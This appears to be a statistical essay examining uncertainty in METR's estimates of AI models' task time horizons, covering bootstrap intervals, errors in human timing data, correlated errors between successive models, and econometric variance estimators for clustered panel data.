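The intervals are wider for the best models because few tasks are hard enough for them. Increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 reduced the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The revised suite soon had too few hard tasks as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

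An interval for the doubling time that treats the models as fixed leaves out chance variation in how good each new model turned out to be. The scatter around the trend line gives a rough idea of how large that variation is. Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96 with 12 frontier models. At 0.96, the standard error from scatter is 1/√(0.96 × 10/0.04), or 6.5% of the slope. The published interval, about ±19%, corresponds to a standard error of 9.7%. If the two sources of error are independent, the combined standard error is √(9.7² + 6.5²) = 11.7%, so an interval for the general pace of progress would be about ±23%.

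### Errors that all models share

Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a sample that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any particular model's horizon. This reasoning holds for errors that affect all task lengths equally, but not for errors confined to some lengths.

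Suppose five models come out 200 days apart, and each has twice the horizon of the one before. For simplicity, assume each horizon depends only on tasks of about that length. The table shows what happens if METR records twice the true human time, either for all tasks or only for those longer than 90 minutes.

| Release day | True horizon (minutes) | All times doubled | Only long tasks' times doubled |
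|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 200 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 400 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 600 | 120 | 240 | 240 |
| 800 | 240 | 480 | 480 |
| Doubling time | 200 days | 200 days | 154 days |

Let x be the release date in steps of 200 days and e the error in a model's horizon, in doublings. The error in the slope is

Σ(x − x̄)·e / Σ(x − x̄)²

An error shared equally by all the models doesn't change the slope, because the deviations x − x̄ sum to zero. The error in long tasks affects only the last two models, whose deviations are 1 and 2, so it adds (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3 to a true slope of 1. This shortens the estimated doubling time from 200 days to 200/1.3 = 154 days.

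Random errors follow the same pattern. METR's intervals have often been about a factor of two in each direction, so each model's standard error is roughly half a doubling. If the five models' errors were independent, the slope would have a standard error of 0.5/√10, or 16%. If all five models shared one error, the slope's standard error would be zero. If the first three shared one error and the last two another, it would be 0.5 × √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 21%. Assuming independence can therefore make the standard error too large or too small.

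A bootstrap for the trend can reproduce these patterns only if each round uses the same resampled tasks for every model. A note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) describes a separate bootstrap for each model. That is fine for a single model's horizon, but in the example it would give a standard error of 16% for the slope regardless of how the models shared their errors.

### Timing errors and changes of task

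When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, an error confined to some task lengths distorted the trend. They used the benchmark's own time estimates, which were far too low for easy tasks. They counted tasks in the shortest category as taking 3.9 minutes, but four of these took METR's professionals 33 minutes on average. This lowered the horizons of weaker models most. Between Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

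METR's revised suite had a similar but smaller effect. Estimates for early versions of GPT-4 fell, while those for recent models rose. The gap between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5 grew from 4.7 to 5.9 doublings, which alone shortens the doubling time between them by 21%. METR's trend since 2023 changed by the same amount. The new doubling time lies inside the old interval, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because, as METR points out, the interval is for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap substantially. METR also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which the bootstrap cannot account for.

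The same caution applies to the rise in horizons from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, because the two figures come from different task suites. The implied doubling time of 4.2 months therefore mixes progress with the change of tasks.

Timing errors are most worrying for long tasks, because METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. According to the note on modelling assumptions, 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To estimate this effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus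 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but hardly changed the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

A fall of 36% is 0.64 of a doubling, which is small compared with the seven or eight doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but large compared with the one or two between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A timing error in long tasks can therefore create or hide a recent acceleration while barely changing the long-run trend. METR (2026) credits the economist Tom Cunningham with this point about the apparent acceleration in 2025, in a note on the limits of the measure.

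*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. This widened the intervals for horizons by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the estimated one.

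The form of the success curve can also shift estimates for recent models more than for older ones. When METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length when few very long tasks constrain it.

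Nguyen and Fithian relaxed the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability can move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase but requires a much larger gain. This makes equal steps on METR's chart hard to compare, although it doesn't undermine the long-run trend. When they plotted estimated ability instead of horizons, the rescaled values almost matched METR's original estimates, with an R² of 0.996.

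### Small samples and overlapping intervals

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, objects that frontier progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. One of the METR paper's authors, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. METR's note on the limits of the measure concedes that the size of the suite was fine at first but had become a problem. The critique is strongest against claims about a single year or a single model, because the long-run slope also uses the shorter tasks. However, the 66 shortest tasks, on which the earliest models' horizons depend, come from only five families.

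When two models attempt the same tasks, their time horizons can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues from overlapping intervals that the measure fails to distinguish Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-4, but overlap alone doesn't establish this. On the revised suite, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes (74 to 201) and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes (117 to 480). In natural logarithms, the difference is 0.57 and the standard errors are about 0.25 and 0.36. If the errors were independent, z would be only 1.3, but the difference is significant if their correlation exceeds 0.60. We can't determine the correlation from the two intervals alone. METR describes the error bars for comparisons as only "a bit smaller", which suggests that pairing helps less here than it does for average scores.

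It is also hard to tell whether growth is exponential or faster. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months under exponential growth, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Moss warns that this interval is too narrow because it was calculated as if the human times were known.

### Errors that persist from one model to the next

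Even with perfect tasks, successive models' deviations from the trend may not be independent. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did unusually well on optimisation tasks. On one, it succeeded in every run, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Leaving out the public tasks, which include several of this kind, lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. If the strength came from Anthropic's training methods, the next Claude model will probably have it too, and both will lie above the trend. New methods can also spread between developers. Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have given horizons a one-time boost in 2024 and 2025.

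Two-way clustering by model and task misses this correlation. If Claude Opus 4.6 is scored on one optimisation task and its successor on another, the two scores share neither a model nor a task, so the estimator omits the product of their residuals. Clustering by developer would include that product, but would still miss correlation caused by methods that spread across the industry.

Suppose the errors of successive, evenly spaced models have a correlation ρ, which falls to ρ² for models two releases apart, ρ³ for three, and so on. A standard error that assumes independent models must then be multiplied by these factors:

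| Correlation between successive models | 12 models | 36 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| 0.8 | 1.57 | 2.42 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a nominal 5% test that uses the actual variance of the errors would reject a true hypothesis about the slope 17% of the time with 12 models and 23% of the time with 36.

Estimating the slope more precisely mainly requires a longer period, because testing more models from the same period may not help much. If successive models in a set of 12 have a correlation of 0.5 and an evaluator adds two models in each gap, making 34, successive models are three times closer in time and their correlation rises to about 0.8. If the models were independent, the additions would reduce the standard error of the slope by 37%. With this correlation, they increase it by about 4%, because the regression gives relatively less weight to the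 first and last models, which are the most informative about the slope.

### Estimators for dependence over time

Econometricians have the same problem in panels of firms and years when shocks carry over from one year to the next. Chiang, Hansen and Sasaki (2024) proposed a variance estimator for this case, which Chen and Vogelsang (2023), in *Fixed-b Asymptotics for Panel Models with Two-Way Clustering*, break down into three familiar parts. If tasks take the place of firms, and models in order of release take the place of years, it is

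V = V(task) + V(order) − V(task and order)

V(task) is the usual variance clustered by task. V(order) adds products of scores from models released close together, whether or not they share a task, with a weight of 1 − m/M for models m releases apart. With M = 4, the weight is 1 for scores from the same model and 3/4 for neighbouring models, then falls to 1/2, 1/4 and zero as the gap grows. The last term removes pairs on the same task, which V(task) already counts. With M = 1 and one answer per cell, the formula reduces to ordinary two-way clustering. Thompson's terms for lagged correlations instead give full weight to every pair up to a cutoff.

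The choice of M involves a trade-off. A small M misses lasting correlation, while a large one makes the estimate noisy and too low. For T models, let b = M/T. Chen and Vogelsang show that the estimated variance is too small by a factor of

1 − b + b²/3

With M = 4, this factor is 0.70 for 12 models and 0.89 for 36, so the standard errors are 16% and 5.5% too small. Dividing the variance estimate by the factor removes this bias. The estimate can still be negative, and up to 6.4% of estimates were in their simulations. They also offer a version without the last term, which has the same strengths and weaknesses as the two-term estimator described earlier.

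The standard error is still noisy after the bias is corrected. Conventional theory lets b shrink to zero as the sample grows, so it treats the standard error as known. Fixed-b theory keeps b at its actual value and gives critical values that allow for the noise. With two-way clustering, these values depend on unknown features of the data, so an analyst has to estimate those features and then simulate the critical values. Chen and Vogelsang find that using the simulated values improves coverage in many cases. But when both indexes are very short, correcting the bias alone can be more accurate.

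*Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering* (Hounyo and Lin, 2026) extends the approach to tables in which neighbouring clusters are correlated along both indexes. Its bootstrap splits each score's contribution to the estimate into a row part, a column part and a remainder, then applies random multipliers that preserve the correlation between neighbours. It first uses the data to select among several limiting distributions, some of them not normal. It does not cover one case, in which weak row or column effects combine with a non-normal interaction, as in the shifted product table described earlier. Accounting for correlation between neighbouring tasks also requires a measure of the distance between them, which benchmarks rarely supply.

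Neither method is reliable with only a few dozen models, because the theory behind both requires many tasks and many releases. With M = 4, a series of 12 models contains only three separate stretches of four, and a series of 36 contains nine. Both methods also assume that the effects common to each period come from a stationary process, one whose behaviour doesn't change over time. Release dates increase over the series, so the bias factor and critical values for stationary data may not apply to a trend. The gaps between releases also vary. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor, whereas the earliest models in the series came out more than a year apart.

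Estimating ρ directly is not much easier. If the true value is 0.5, the estimate from T models has a standard error of roughly √(0.75/T), which is 0.25 with 12 models and 0.14 with 36. The estimate is also likely to be too low, because the fitted line absorbs part of any lasting deviation. An evaluator can instead resample tasks jointly for all models and report how the interval for the slope changes under several assumed values of ρ.

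For the original trend, a correlation of 0.5 raises the standard error due to scatter from 6.5% to 9.3%, and the total standard error to √(9.7² + 9.3²) = 13.4%. The interval widens from about ±23% to about ±26%. Growth is nearly 90% faster with a doubling time of 3.6 months than with one of 207 days, so correlated models alone are unlikely to explain the difference, although the change of tasks could explain part of it.
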